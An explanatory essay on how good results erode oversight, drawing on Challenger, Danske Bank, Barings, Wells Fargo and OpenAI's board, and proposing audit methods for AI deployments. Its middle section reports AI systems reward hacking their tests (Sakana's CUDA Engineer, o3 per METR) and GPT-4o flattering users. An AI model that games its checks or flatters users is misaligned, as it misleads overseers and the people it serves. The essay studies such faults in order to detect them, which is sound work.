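The shuttle had flown 24 times without a disaster before Challenger's last launch. That record leaves open a failure rate as high as about 12% per flight, using the exact formula, which is more accurate than the rule of three for so few trials. NASA had declared the shuttle "operational", rather than experimental, after only four flights, which leave open a rate as high as about 53%. Engineers also had tests and calculations to rely on, but the presidential commission that investigated the accident thought the flight record had encouraged them to take greater risks, apparently "because they got away with it the last time".

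Organisations also have good reasons to relax a standard, since first standards are often guesses. Suppose an insurer decides that its AI system may wrongly reject no more than 1% of claims. The rate reaches 1.5%, nobody complains, and managers accept it. Next quarter they compare 2% with 1.5% and accept that too. After two years the rate is 5%, though nobody ever approved a move from 1% to 5%. To make that change for good reasons, managers would compare the new figure with the original one, find out how the extra rejections had harmed claimants, and state what evidence would lead them to restore the old limit. They would also need evidence that could have counted against the change. The lack of a disaster so far hardly meets that requirement, because there would probably be none for a while even if the new limit were dangerous.

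The difference is harder to see from inside the organisation. NASA's engineers analysed the O-ring damage before each launch and believed they understood it. They were willing to ground the shuttle for problems that looked clearly dangerous, such as a cracked fuel duct in the main engine, but the O-rings never looked that dangerous, and the launch schedule left no time to study thoroughly a problem the shuttle seemed to be surviving. In 2003 the shuttle Columbia was lost after a piece of foam insulation struck its wing, and investigators found that NASA had come to accept foam strikes in much the same way.

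### Watching a machine that rarely fails

People also pay less attention to a machine that has worked well. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) gave volunteers several simulated flight tasks to do at once, with an automated system handling one of them. The volunteers missed more of the system's failures when its reliability had been constant than when it had varied. The problem disappeared when watching the system was their only task, so it seems to have come from turning their attention to other work.

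Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people supervise Claude Code, the company's programming agent, an AI system that can take actions such as running code. By default, users must approve each action, but they can switch to automatic approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while people with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of its turns (the stretches of work between starting and stopping), compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving every step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong.

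That is plausible, and it would mean that automatic approval alone is a poor measure of complacency. Someone who has to approve every action has less need to interrupt, because they can refuse at the next request. But the rise in interruptions is small, and The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Many interruptions have little to do with catching errors. In 17% of them the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to carry on alone. Anthropic notes that experienced users may simply be attempting harder tasks. Among its staff, average interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled.

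Harder work can also get less supervision. In Anthropic's data from customers who build their own agents, a person was involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on the most complex ones. On complex tasks in Claude Code, the agent stops to ask for clarification more often than users interrupt it. Anthropic counts these pauses as an important form of oversight, but a user who waits for them relies on the agent to notice its own mistakes, much as Enron's directors relied on managers to raise problems.

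Anthropic also cites a 2025 study by Sarkar, which found that experienced developers are more likely to accept code written by agents. They may be getting careless, or they may be giving better instructions and getting better code. To tell which, researchers would need to plant faults and count how many of them users catch, as Parasuraman and colleagues did with their simulated failures. Anthropic counted approvals and interruptions, so its data show that people supervise agents differently but not whether they now miss more faults. Code is also unusually easy to check, because users can test it before they release it.

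### From individuals to boards

None of these studies observed a board overseeing an AI system. Outcome bias is probably the finding that applies best to boards, since judging managers' decisions is a large part of a director's job and the NASA staff in the near-miss study showed the bias despite their professional experience. But directors have more at stake than experimental subjects and can ask for more evidence before they decide.

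The research on attention applies less directly to boards, since they read reports a few times a year rather than watching a screen for failures. But directors do have competing tasks, and a system that causes no trouble is easy to move down the agenda. Companies may do the same on a larger scale. Georgetown McDonough School of Business, describing an airline safety study by Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, explains that success leads decision makers to settle into established routines and search less for improvements.

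Vaughan's account of NASA is the closest parallel to a boardroom, because it covers formal reviews by people with the power to stop a launch. NASA's Flight Readiness Review had four levels, encouraged adversarial questioning and was open to everyone. It still approved flight after flight despite O-ring damage, because senior reviewers depended on the project groups for their information and analysis. NASA's internal safety staff could not run their own tests, and they depended for money and authority on the organisation they were checking. An outside safety panel was independent but inspected infrequently, and engineers brought it only problems they had already classed as serious. Vaughan calls this "structural secrecy". Everyone at NASA knew about the damage and nobody was hiding it, but the reviewers learned how serious it was from the people who had already decided it was acceptable.

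## When an extraordinary result is itself a warning

Although a long clean record usually makes it more likely that a system is sound, an extraordinary result can make it less likely, because some faults produce better figures than honest work could.

### How a result can be too good

Suppose that 2% of 100,000 units, which could be bank branches, trading desks or AI deployments, are unsound. An extreme result, such as a profit many times the usual level, appears in 1 in 10 unsound units and 1 in 1,000 sound ones. That makes 200 of the 2,000 unsound units and 98 of the 98,000 sound ones, so about 67% of the 298 units with the extreme result are unsound.

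This calculation applies Bayes' rule and is shorter when written in odds. Before anyone sees a result, the odds that a unit is unsound are 2 to 98. The extreme result is 100 times as common among unsound units as among sound ones, so seeing it raises the odds to 200 to 98. An ordinary result changes the odds much less. Of the 99,702 units without the extreme result, 1,800 (1.8%) are unsound, compared with 2% of all units.

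Whether an extreme result is a warning depends heavily on how often such results occur when nothing is wrong. In AI, breakthroughs are now common, and a system that does a month's work in an afternoon may simply be that good. But more capable systems may also be better at exploiting flaws in how people grade them, which would make extreme results more common among unsound systems too.

| Sound units with the extreme result | Unsound units with it | Chance that a unit showing it is unsound |
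|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 | 67% |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 | 17% |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 | 2% |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 2 | 51% |

Suppose, as in the earlier example, that an unsound unit costs 400 and a check costs 10. A board that knew only that 98% of units are sound would skip the check. After an extreme result it should check, even if breakthroughs are as common as in the table's second row, because the check would avert an expected loss of about 68. Checking would stop being worthwhile only if breakthroughs occurred in at least about 8% of sound units. Spectacular AI results can therefore be worth checking even if most of them hold up.

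Nobody can look up these frequencies, since many faults are never discovered. A board can at least ask how many comparable systems have produced such a result and then passed an independent check.

### Danske Bank's 402% return

Danske Bank, the largest bank in Denmark, bought the Finnish bank Sampo in 2007 and with it a small Estonian bank, which became a Danske branch. Some of the branch's customers lived or had their companies outside Estonia, many of them in Russia, the United Kingdom and the British Virgin Islands. Danske hired the law firm Bruun & Hjejle to investigate these non-resident customers. According to the firm's *Report on the Non-Resident Portfolio at Danske Bank’s Estonian branch* (2018), the branch had between 3,000 and 4,000 of them at most times, and about €200 billion flowed through their accounts between 2007 and 2015. By September 2018, the investigators had examined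 about 6,200 of these customers and found the vast majority suspicious. *The Danske Bank Money Laundering Scandal* (Bjerregaard and Kirchmaier, 2019) points out that the press often treated the whole €200 billion as laundered money, although it included legal transactions.

In 2013 the portfolio at Danske's Estonian branch returned 402% on the capital Danske had allocated to it, according to the Danish Financial Supervisory Authority's *Danske Bank’s management and governance in relation to the AML case* (2018), a memorandum on the bank's failure to prevent money laundering. The branch as a whole returned 60%, while Danske's branches in Lithuania and Latvia returned 16% and 7%. Bloomberg's *Danske's 402% Return Should Have Raised Red Flag, FSA Says* (2018) gives the group's return as 6.9%.

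Part of the explanation is innocent. Return on allocated capital is profit divided by the capital a bank sets aside against losses. This business needed very little capital because it consisted largely of payments, and customers who traded currencies put up deposits as collateral. The portfolio made DKK 325 million (Danish kroner) before loan losses, so a return of 402% implies capital of only about DKK 81 million. Any business that needs almost no capital can have a very high return. Jesper Berg, the head of the Danish regulator, accepted this point to Bloomberg but said the return was still far beyond what a bank would normally make.

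The capital was low because Danske had counted the risk that customers would not repay, but not the risk of handling criminals' money. In 2018 the regulator initially estimated that Danske needed at least DKK 5 billion of extra capital for compliance and reputational risks. If the bank had held that much against the portfolio in 2013, the same profit would have been a return of about 6.4%, slightly below the group's. The comparison is rough, because the DKK 5 billion was for the whole bank and the regulator set it after the scandal broke. But it suggests that much of the extraordinary return came from leaving that risk out of the capital calculation.

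Other figures were harder to explain. The non-resident customers made up 2% to 4% of the branch's customers but generated 49% of its profit before loan losses in 2007 and 99% in 2013. It was not obvious why they would pay so much to move money through a small Estonian branch. In October 2012 a member of Danske's Executive Board, its top management, approved a memorandum about the customers' currency trading, but added a handwritten note asking what motivated them to open accounts there. A year later, staff in the division responsible for the branch wrote that "over-normal profit is usually a warning sign, superior service or not". They were worried that some customers did not seem to care about price.

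### Why Danske thought its controls worked

Danske's head office in Copenhagen received warnings from the start. In 2007 Russia's central bank wrote to it, through the Danish regulator, about possible tax evasion and money laundering worth billions of roubles a month. The Estonian regulator issued a critical inspection report the same year, but Danske told the Danish regulator that the inspection had led to no material observations. Danske's directors heard about the Russian letter, but Bruun & Hjejle found no sign that they received an update or learned of the Estonian report.

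Managers sometimes took a warning as a good sign. In 2010 Danske's Executive Board learned that the bank's Estonian branch had filed 30% of the country's reports of suspicious activity. Someone at the meeting said this was because Danske had higher standards than other banks in Estonia.

Much of the reassurance came from the branch itself. When the Danish regulator asked about the branch in 2012, head-office staff relied on the branch's own account to reply that its controls matched the risk. In April 2013 branch managers met the Estonian regulator and drafted the minutes, which said that the regulator found the branch's rules satisfactory. The regulator added that the branch's appetite for risk looked above average for Estonia. Danske's compliance department later told the board that the Estonian regulator had confirmed the procedures were appropriate. Internal auditors had also given the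 branch's anti-money-laundering work the best of four ratings in November 2012.

The directors knew that the branch was very profitable. In May 2011 managers showed them that its return on equity before loan losses had risen from 45% in 2007 to 58% in 2010. The presentation did not mention the non-resident customers.

In 2013 one of the two banks that handled the branch's dollar payments ended the relationship because of concerns about money laundering. Danske replaced it with another bank and began a review of the non-resident business. In October, when executives discussed reducing that business, the chief executive, Thomas Borgen, asked for a "middle ground" and a further meeting. Bruun & Hjejle found no record that the meeting took place.

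### The whistleblower and the board

On December 27, 2013, a branch employee reported to senior staff that a customer, a British partnership, had filed false accounts. It had told the UK companies register that it was dormant, although it had $965,418 on deposit at the branch. Someone at the branch then helped the partnership file new accounts, which showed about $25,000. Anyone with access to the customer's balance could easily have found the discrepancy by looking up a public document.

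Auditors from outside the branch visited in February 2014 and confirmed several of the problems. An employee told them that the branch did not identify some companies' real owners because doing so could cause trouble for clients if the Russian authorities asked for information. Danske stopped accepting most new non-resident customers and closed a bond-trading business with unregulated intermediaries. But executives cancelled a planned outside investigation of the whistleblower's allegations and gave the work to the compliance department. The department received a list that omitted some of the allegations, including the claim that employees were colluding with customers. In October 2014 Danske's audit committee nevertheless read that all the allegations had been investigated.

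The board knew about the whistleblower's reports and the Estonian regulator's damning 2014 inspection report but never received either. According to the Danish FSA, minutes from that year show that directors took an interest in the branch's earnings but record no significant comments on its money-laundering problems. One director did call for close monitoring of the region and a positive approach to whistleblowers, and directors later said the minutes had omitted other comments. In June, Borgen warned the board that hurrying to leave the Baltic countries could lower the price of the business. Danske did not close the last non-resident accounts until early 2016.

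Bruun & Hjejle concluded that the directors had breached no legal duty, largely because reports of problems came with assurances that managers were dealing with them. The firm advised Danske on other matters and did not call its investigation fully independent. It also asked whether the directors had broken the law, which is an easier test to pass than whether they had scrutinised the branch. Before 2014 the directors had a fair excuse, because auditors and compliance staff kept reassuring them. By the end of April 2014 they knew that a whistleblower had come forward and that auditors had found serious faults. Failing to ask for the underlying documents after that would have been a lapse.

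The directors also argued that the branch was too small for close attention because it held about 0.5% of the group's assets and earned about 2% of its profit. But a small unit can still do serious damage. In 2022 Danske pleaded guilty to conspiring to commit bank fraud by misleading American banks about the branch's customers and controls. It agreed to forfeit $2.059 billion, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Danske Bank Pleads Guilty to Fraud on U.S. Banks*. That was roughly ten times the DKK 1.5 billion that Danske earned directly from non-resident customers between 2007 and 2015.

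The 402% return may have been weak evidence of a fault by itself. Suppose, using invented figures, that the initial chance of a fault is 2%, and that 1 in 10 unsound payment businesses with so little capital would show such a ratio, compared with 1 in 20 sound ones. The ratio then raises the chance of a fault only to 4%. Now suppose that another bank is 20 times as likely to cut off an unsound branch over money laundering as a sound one. If the two clues are independent, that bank's departure raises the chance from 4% to 45%. The example suggests that Danske could have used the ratio as a reason to find out what its customers were paying for.

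### The profits at Barings

Unlike Danske's profit, the profit at the London merchant bank Barings was false. Nick Leeson, who ran the bank's futures business in Singapore, was gambling on Japanese markets and hiding his losses. His managers believed he was making money at almost no risk through arbitrage, which means buying something on one exchange and selling it for slightly more on another. According to The Independent, Leeson lost £21 million in 1993, £185 million in 1994 and £619 million in the first two months of 1995, while reporting profits. Barings collapsed on February 26, 1995.

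The Board of Banking Supervision's *Report into the collapse of Barings Bank* (1995), published that July, found that managers should have seen the profits as "abnormal and questionable", especially in 1994. Kenneth Clarke, the finance minister, summarised the official inquiry's findings for Parliament (Hansard, 1995). The bank's chairman, Peter Baring, had called Leeson's earnings "pleasantly surprising", The Independent reported.

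Very high profits from a nearly riskless trade should have puzzled them, because other traders would normally copy the trade until the price gap closed. The business also kept needing more cash, which the London office sent to Singapore without any independent check, apparently believing that it was lending to clients. Those loans would have come to more than £300 million, but the clients had put up only about £31 million in collateral.

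Leeson also ran the back office, which processed the paperwork for his own trades. Internal auditors recommended in 1994 that he give up one of the two jobs, but Barings did not act on their advice. The inquiry criticised the Bank of England less, and thought it was entitled to rely on managers' explanations of the profits. That seems generous, since the managers had never tested those explanations.

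### AI systems that scored well because of a fault

In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that writes faster versions of the low-level programs that run on graphics chips. Sakana reported that some of these versions ran 10 to 100 times faster than standard code. Outside programmers soon tested the published code, and one found that it made a calculation about three times slower. Sakana then acknowledged that its system had found flaws in the testing software that let some programs avoid a proper check of their answers. The huge speed-ups were a sign of this reward hacking.

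As with Leeson's arbitrage, people had reason to be suspicious before anyone found the fault. Specialists had spent years making the standard code fast, so a real hundredfold improvement was unlikely. Lucas Beyer, a researcher at OpenAI, also noted that Sakana had run its speed tests twice and got wildly different results, which should have made the company stop and think. Because Sakana had published the code, outsiders could check it quickly and with little effort.

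In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and endorsed bad ideas, and OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this had probably weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. Before the launch, the model had done well in automated tests, and a small group of users who tried it had seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and went ahead.

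Those user ratings were genuine, but flattery can raise approval without making a model more useful, so this fault improved the model's ratings. The results were also not extraordinary enough to trigger a check for being too good. The best warning came from the expert testers, but OpenAI weighed their unease against the favourable numbers and overruled them.

Reward hacking can be common enough to cast doubt on an outstanding score. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 exploited the scoring in about 30% of its attempts at one set of AI-research tasks. On a broader set of mostly software tasks, the rate was below 1%. METR thought this might be partly because the model could see the scoring code in the first set. If 30% of attempts involve an exploit, and an exploit is only twice as likely as honest work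 to produce an outstanding score, then about 46% of outstanding scores are false. The 30% applies to one model on one set of tasks, so a company would need to measure the rate for its own system.

### How trading firms explain a profit

Trading firms use a routine check called profit attribution to catch profits like Leeson's. Staff break a gain down into its sources and see how much remains unexplained. Suppose a trader's holdings gain £50,000 for every point a share index rises. The index rises 120 points in a day, which should earn £6 million, and new trades bring in another £1 million. If the trader reports a profit of £10 million, £3 million is unexplained. The trader may have taken a risk the firm does not know about or valued something wrongly.

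Options need more terms, because their value does not move in a straight line with the market. A common approximation is:

profit ≈ Δ·dS + ½Γ·(dS)² + ν·dσ + Θ·dt + new trades and fees + unexplained remainder

Here dS is the change in the underlying asset's price, dσ is the change in its expected volatility, and dt is the time that has passed. Delta (Δ), vega (ν) and theta (Θ) measure how much the option's value responds to these three respectively, and gamma (Γ) measures how delta changes as the asset's price moves.

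Attribution can fail if the trader supplies the prices. A trader who overvalues a rarely traded asset will report a false gain, and attribution will fully account for that gain because it uses the same false price. Firms therefore also have staff outside the trading desk revalue its holdings using exchange prices, brokers' quotes or recent deals. The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, expects banks to do this at least monthly.

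At Barings the calculation would have been simple, because arbitrage profit is roughly the number of contracts traded multiplied by the average price gap, minus costs. London staff could have estimated the gap from published prices and got the number of contracts from the exchanges, without relying on Leeson's records.

Attribution would have worked less well at Danske, where high fees and low capital explained the whole 402%. The bank would also have needed evidence from outside the branch to find out why customers paid those fees. When the bank let the branch review its own customers in 2014, internal auditors found that the branch had approved some it should have dropped. Berg concluded from the case that a bank should be as alert when it makes a lot of money as when it loses a lot.

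### Profit attribution for an AI system

An AI deployment has no market price, but independent staff can still work out where its gains come from. For example, if an insurer's managers reported that a new AI claims system saved £20 million in its first year, independent staff could trace the source of those savings.

The insurer can start by continuing to send a random tenth of claims to human staff as a comparison group. Suppose a mild winter made those claims cheaper too, by the equivalent of £6 million across the whole business. The AI system can then account for at most £14 million of the saving. The claims have to be chosen at random, because if managers gave the AI system the easy ones, it would look better than it is.

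Engineers can then switch off one part of the system at a time on randomly chosen claims. Suppose £4 million of the saving disappears without automatic document reading, and £8 million disappears without the step that asks claimants for more paperwork. That leaves £2 million unexplained. The effects of real components rarely add up so neatly, because some components duplicate each other and others work only in combination.

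It is odd that extra paperwork saves so much, so the insurer should audit whatever decides that a claim has gone well. If the system counts a claim as resolved when the claimant stops writing, it scores well whenever somebody gives up. Reviewers who do not report to the system's managers can re-examine a random sample of resolved claims without seeing the system's verdicts. They should also use some tests that the developers never used, since the system may have learned to exploit the familiar ones. OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o suggests that a comparison group cannot replace these checks, because comparing two versions by how much users like them will favour the one that flatters.

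The remaining task is to look for costs that the system has moved to other people. The insurer's staff could phone claimants who gave up and work out what the company owed them. If that comes to £5 million, the real gain is £9 million, including the £2 million that nobody has explained. The insurer's accounts would never show the £5 million as a loss. Similarly, when automated systems raised revenue for public agencies by pursuing people for money they did not owe, the agencies' accounts did not show the harm.

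A full attribution is expensive, so a board would reserve it for large or surprising gains, perhaps above a threshold set in advance. Some results are much easier to check. If an AI system writes a faster program, engineers can run it on fresh inputs and time it. If it proves a theorem in a formal language, a computer can check every step. Savings and satisfaction scores are harder to verify because they only stand in for what the company wants, and a system can improve them without doing its job better.

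## How success gives managers power over their boards

The boards described so far decide for themselves how closely to check. A successful chief executive can also bargain for less checking, and has the most leverage when results are best. That bargain can change who sits on the board, so its effects may outlast the good results.

### The bargain

*Endogenously Chosen Boards of Directors and Their Monitoring of the CEO* (Hermalin and Weisbach, 1998) introduced the standard model of this bargain. A later survey, *The Role of Boards of Directors in Corporate Governance* (Adams, Hermalin and Weisbach, 2008), sets out its steps. A chief executive runs the company for a while, and the board uses the results to revise its estimate of the executive's ability. If the estimate is too low, the board hires a replacement. Otherwise it negotiates with the executive over pay and board membership. The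 resulting board then decides whether to gather more evidence about the executive, and may still dismiss the executive after seeing it.

The revised estimate is a weighted average:

new estimate = *w* × what the results suggest + (1 − *w*) × old estimate

The weight *w* is between 0 and 1, and it is larger when results depend more on ability and less on luck. Suppose the board expected its chief executive to add £10 million a year, the same as the best available replacement. Judged on results alone, the executive adds £50 million. If *w* is one half, the board's new estimate is halfway between the two, at £30 million, so the executive now seems to be worth £20 million a year more than a replacement.

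That gap makes further evidence less valuable, because evidence only helps if it could change the board's decision. Suppose an investigation is equally likely to raise or lower the board's estimate of the executive's value by £15 million. Before the good results, the executive and the replacement looked equally able, so the board would have gained £15 million by switching after bad news, and the investigation was worth £7.5 million on average. With a gap of £10 million, switching after bad news would gain only £5 million, so the investigation would be worth £2.5 million. With a gap of £20 million it would be worth nothing, because the executive would still look £5 million better than the replacement after bad news.

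The gap also gives the executive bargaining power. Executives value their jobs for more than the pay, and an investigation can only make dismissal more likely, so they want a board that is less inclined to investigate. Directors concede this more readily than higher pay because they start with roughly the amount of checking they think best. Checking slightly less than that does little harm, whereas every extra pound of salary costs a full pound.

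Suppose that cutting the yearly chance of an investigation by *m* percentage points costs the company £10,000 × *m*², and that the executive values each point as much as £100,000 of pay. The first point costs the company £10,000, the fifth £90,000 and the sixth £110,000. The board would therefore cut the chance by five points before it offered any cash. Those five points cost the company £250,000 and are worth £500,000 to the executive.

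Nobody in the model is careless or dishonest, but by the time its confidence falls, a board that has made this bargain may have too few members who want to check. A board following the two-threshold rule can start checking again as soon as its confidence falls.

### What board records show

*CEO-Board Dynamics* (Graham, Kim and Leary, 2019) covers more than 16,000 chief executives of listed US companies from 1918 to 2011. It counts directors as independent if they had never been officers of the company and did not share the chief executive's surname. Boards became less independent the longer a chief executive stayed, and the decline was steeper after strong results, as the model predicts.

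The decline was also tiny, at 0.14 percentage points a year. At that rate, a board of ten would take about 70 years to lose one independent director. A company's earliest recorded board predicted its later boards much better than the chief executive's tenure did. Graham and colleagues found no decline after 2002, when the main US stock exchanges began to require that most directors be independent.

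Successful executives may have gained influence in other ways. After the exchanges changed their rules, a chief executive's tenure became more strongly linked to the chance of also chairing the board. The surname test also misses directors who are friends of the chief executive or owe their seats to the chief executive's support. The records are therefore good evidence that success seldom changes a board much formally, but weaker evidence about whether the same directors become less willing to probe.

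### Luck that looks like skill

In the model, directors know how much of a good result to put down to luck, but real directors may not. Suppose a company's shares usually move 1.2 times as much as its industry's. If the industry rises 25%, the company should rise 30%, so a chief executive who delivers 24% has done 6 points worse than expected. If the industry falls 25%, the company should fall 30%, so a chief executive whose company falls 36% has also done 6 points worse than expected. A board that judged skill alone would treat the two executives alike.

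Jenter and Kanaan (2015), in *CEO Turnover and Relative Performance Evaluation*, concluded that boards do not fully separate a chief executive's performance from the industry's when deciding whether to dismiss them. They studied 3,365 changes of chief executive between 1993 and 2009 and classed 875 as forced. When the industry's contribution to a company's performance fell from the top tenth to the bottom tenth, the chance of a forced exit doubled. Industry conditions had little effect on the dismissal of executives who outperformed their industry, but boards dismissed far fewer underperformers in good times than in bad.

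Boards could have sound reasons for this. A downturn may call for different skills, or reveal weaknesses that a boom hides. Jenter and Kanaan consider these explanations as well as a simpler one, that boards blame and credit executives for things they did not control.

The pattern may not be real. In *Robust Models of CEO Turnover*, Fee, Hadlock and colleagues (2018) found that the evidence for an industry effect was "weak and fragile", although a company's own performance strongly predicted whether its chief executive left. Many researchers use press reports and whether the executive was under 60 to decide if an exit was forced. Journalists may be quicker to call a departure a sacking when results are bad, and Fee and colleagues point out that this alone could produce a spurious link. Small changes in how researchers measured share returns also affected the results.

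Given that rebuttal, it is not safe to conclude that boards routinely mistake industry growth for an executive's skill. But both studies looked at dismissals, which boards must decide deliberately and can take advice on. Directors who discount luck when considering whether to fire someone may still be swayed by it when deciding how many questions to ask at an ordinary meeting.

### Trust and unspoken doubts

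Bargaining is only one way for a board to become less demanding. Sundaramurthy and Lewis (2003), in *Control and collaboration*, start from two theories of what boards are for. Agency theory holds that managers serve their own interests unless someone controls them, while stewardship theory holds that many managers want the company to do well and work better when directors trust and help them. They argue that a board needs both control and collaboration, but that each tends to reinforce itself.

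When a company is doing well, directors and managers work together, and the good results seem to prove that they were right to trust each other. They increasingly agree with each other and credit their own strategy for the success. As this repeats, hard questions start to look disloyal, and directors stop asking them. This argument is theoretical and does not show how often this happens.

Many directors see themselves mainly as collaborators. Adams and colleagues cite a survey, taken mostly outside the United States, in which 75% of directors said they set strategy and overall direction, but only 45% said they oversaw or monitored top managers.

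Explanations of this kind are also easy to apply after a disaster. An official inquiry into Ireland's banking crisis, led by the Finnish former regulator Peter Nyberg, blamed it partly on groupthink, in which members of a group put agreement ahead of a sound decision. In an interview for *Why Do Intelligent and Experienced Boards Make Poor Decisions?* (Abrahams, 2015), Nyberg said he had recognised the essentials of groupthink but had not tested for it in detail, and described the exercise as "not strictly speaking a scientific effort".

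Directors may also keep their doubts to themselves. Psychologists call it "pluralistic ignorance" when members of a group privately disagree with what the group is doing but each believes the others support it. Westphal and Bednar (2005), in *Pluralistic ignorance in corporate boards and firms' strategic persistence*, surveyed outside directors at medium-sized US companies (more than 200 companies, according to Stanford Social Innovation Review). Directors underestimated how many colleagues shared their concerns about strategy, so they raised those concerns less often, and their companies were less likely to change course.

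These findings concern companies that were performing poorly. Directors of a thriving company probably have fewer doubts to hide, but a director with doubts has more reason to think that nobody else shares them, since the results seem to show that the strategy is working. The study did not test this, and good results might instead make directors relaxed enough to speak up.

Westphal and Bednar also found that friendships among outside directors made the problem less severe, perhaps because friends can admit their doubts to each other. Closeness to the chief executive may still make those doubts harder to voice, so the effect of close relationships on a board seems to depend on whom the directors are close to.

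### Wells Fargo's star division

Wells Fargo, one of the largest US banks, came out of the 2008 financial crisis with a better reputation. In 2013 The Economist treated it as the crisis's winner and praised its cross-selling, which means selling more products to existing customers. In September 2016 the authorities fined the bank $185 million because employees under pressure to meet sales targets had opened accounts without customers' permission, about two million of them by one estimate. Each of these accounts counted as a sale, so they improved the sales figures that people admired.

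Four independent directors led Wells Fargo's own inquiry. Their *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017) put most of the blame on Carrie Tolstedt, the head of the retail bank. She "did not like to be challenged or hear negative information", according to a passage quoted in Canadian HR Reporter's *Wells Fargo board's report is too kind to itself*. The bank told the heads of its divisions to "run it like you own it", and central control staff deferred to them.

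PYMNTS reported that the chief executive, John Stumpf, heard about numerous complaints as early as 2012. But he had championed cross-selling through decades of success, and he left the retail bank to deal with the problem on its own. He had also worked with Tolstedt for a long time and greatly admired her, according to Lincoln Daily News' *'Best banker in America'* (2017). The bargaining model covers only a board and a chief executive, but the same reasoning applies to a chief executive and a division head. Tolstedt's record made her look very hard to replace, so Stumpf would have thought that investigating her division had little to gain him and could damage a valued relationship.

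The directors were much less critical of themselves. They reported that managers did not tell the board that sales practices were a noteworthy risk until 2014, and then understated the problem's scale. They also said they did not learn until September 2016 that the bank had fired 5,300 employees in five years over sales practices, according to Fox Business' *Wells Claws Back $75 Million More From Ex-Executives*.

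ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication, was unconvinced because three of the four directors who led the inquiry had joined the board before December 2013, when the Los Angeles Times exposed the bank's sales practices. ProMarket also argues that the board backed Stumpf, who was both its chairman and the chief executive, until a hostile hearing in Congress led to his resignation, and turned critical only once he had gone. It says this suggests that Stumpf had captured the board. But Wells Fargo (2017) dates the start of the investigation to September 2016, the month before he left. The fine and the public anger came in the same few weeks, and could have changed the directors' minds even if Stumpf had not captured the board.

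The newspaper article is harder for the directors to explain away, because its warning reached them without passing through managers. An obvious follow-up was to ask how many people the bank had fired for faking sales, yet by their own account the directors did not have the full number for almost three years. Unless managers answered that question falsely, the directors missed a chance to investigate.

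### OpenAI in November 2023

OpenAI's board did act against a successful chief executive, Sam Altman. On November 17, 2023, a year after the release of ChatGPT made the company famous, four of the six directors on its controlling non-profit board dismissed him. The four were the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the outside directors Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. They announced that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board".

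More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then threatened to leave, and Microsoft, its largest investor, offered them jobs. Within five days the company agreed to take Altman back. D'Angelo was the only one of the four who kept a seat on the board.

In Hermalin and Weisbach's model, an executive's power depends on how much better it is for the firm to keep the executive than to hire someone else. At OpenAI, a successor to Altman would have had hardly any staff, so that difference was enormous however able the successor was. Altman and the board bargained after his dismissal rather than before it, but as the model predicts, the board ended up with fewer of the directors who had challenged him. He did give up his own seat for some months and accept an outside review. The employees' threat to leave is also an imperfect measure of their faith in him, because many expected to sell shares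 in a deal that his removal had put at risk.

The two sides still disagree about whether the board was right. In a 2024 podcast interview, Toner said the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, that Altman had not told it he owned OpenAI's start-up fund, and that he had given it inaccurate information about safety processes. Altman said he disagreed significantly with her recollection. Two of the new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, replied in The Economist that ChatGPT was a research project built on a model already available for months. In a 2025 blog post, Altman called the episode "a big failure of governance by well-meaning people, myself included".

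Sutskever gave his account under oath in October 2025, in a deposition for Musk v. Altman, the lawsuit by OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk that went to trial in 2026. He had written a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying, and sent it only to the three outside directors because he feared that Altman would make the matter disappear. He had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but waited until most of the board was not obviously friendly with Altman. His account supports the model's assumption that a board's membership affects whether it acts on doubts, and shows that a director can keep such doubts private for a year or more.

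Much of the memo's evidence came from one executive, Mira Murati, and Sutskever acknowledged that he had not checked some of it with the people involved. The law firm WilmerHale, which the new board hired to review the dismissal, found that the old board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It also found that the directors had acted without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond. The outside directors were formally independent and held no shares in the company, but they lacked a body of tested evidence to show employees and investors, who knew Altman mainly by his results.

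### Does a proven executive deserve more freedom?

An executive with a long record of good decisions has a reasonable claim to more freedom. *CEO Power and Board Dynamics* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) explains that talented executives may end up with less independent boards in an equilibrium that neither side has reason to change. Adams and colleagues describe other models in which a weaker board gets better work from its chief executive. A board that can fire the executive at any time can use that threat to take back the rewards of work already done, which gives the executive less reason to do the work.

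Share prices offer some evidence against this defence. Graham and colleagues found that when a chief executive died suddenly, the company's shares did about 3% better if the executive had been powerful, meaning a founder, a long-serving chief or one who also chaired the board. If powerful executives owed their position only to exceptional ability, investors should have been sorrier to lose them than to lose less powerful ones. Investors may have thought that these executives had stayed too long and that their boards would never have removed them.

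A board can also give an executive freedom to make decisions and keep its own checks. In the earlier example, an executive worth £20 million more than any replacement was not worth investigating, but only because the board was deciding whether to replace them. Suppose there is also a 3% chance that one of the company's AI systems has a hidden fault that would cost £400 million. A reliable check costing £10 million would avert an expected loss of £12 million, and the board could keep the executive whatever it found.

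## Overseers who share in the gains

A chief executive has to bargain for less checking, but some overseers need no persuading because they gain from the results they are supposed to question. Overseers with this kind of shared stake include a director paid in shares and a public agency that keeps the penalties its own software imposes.

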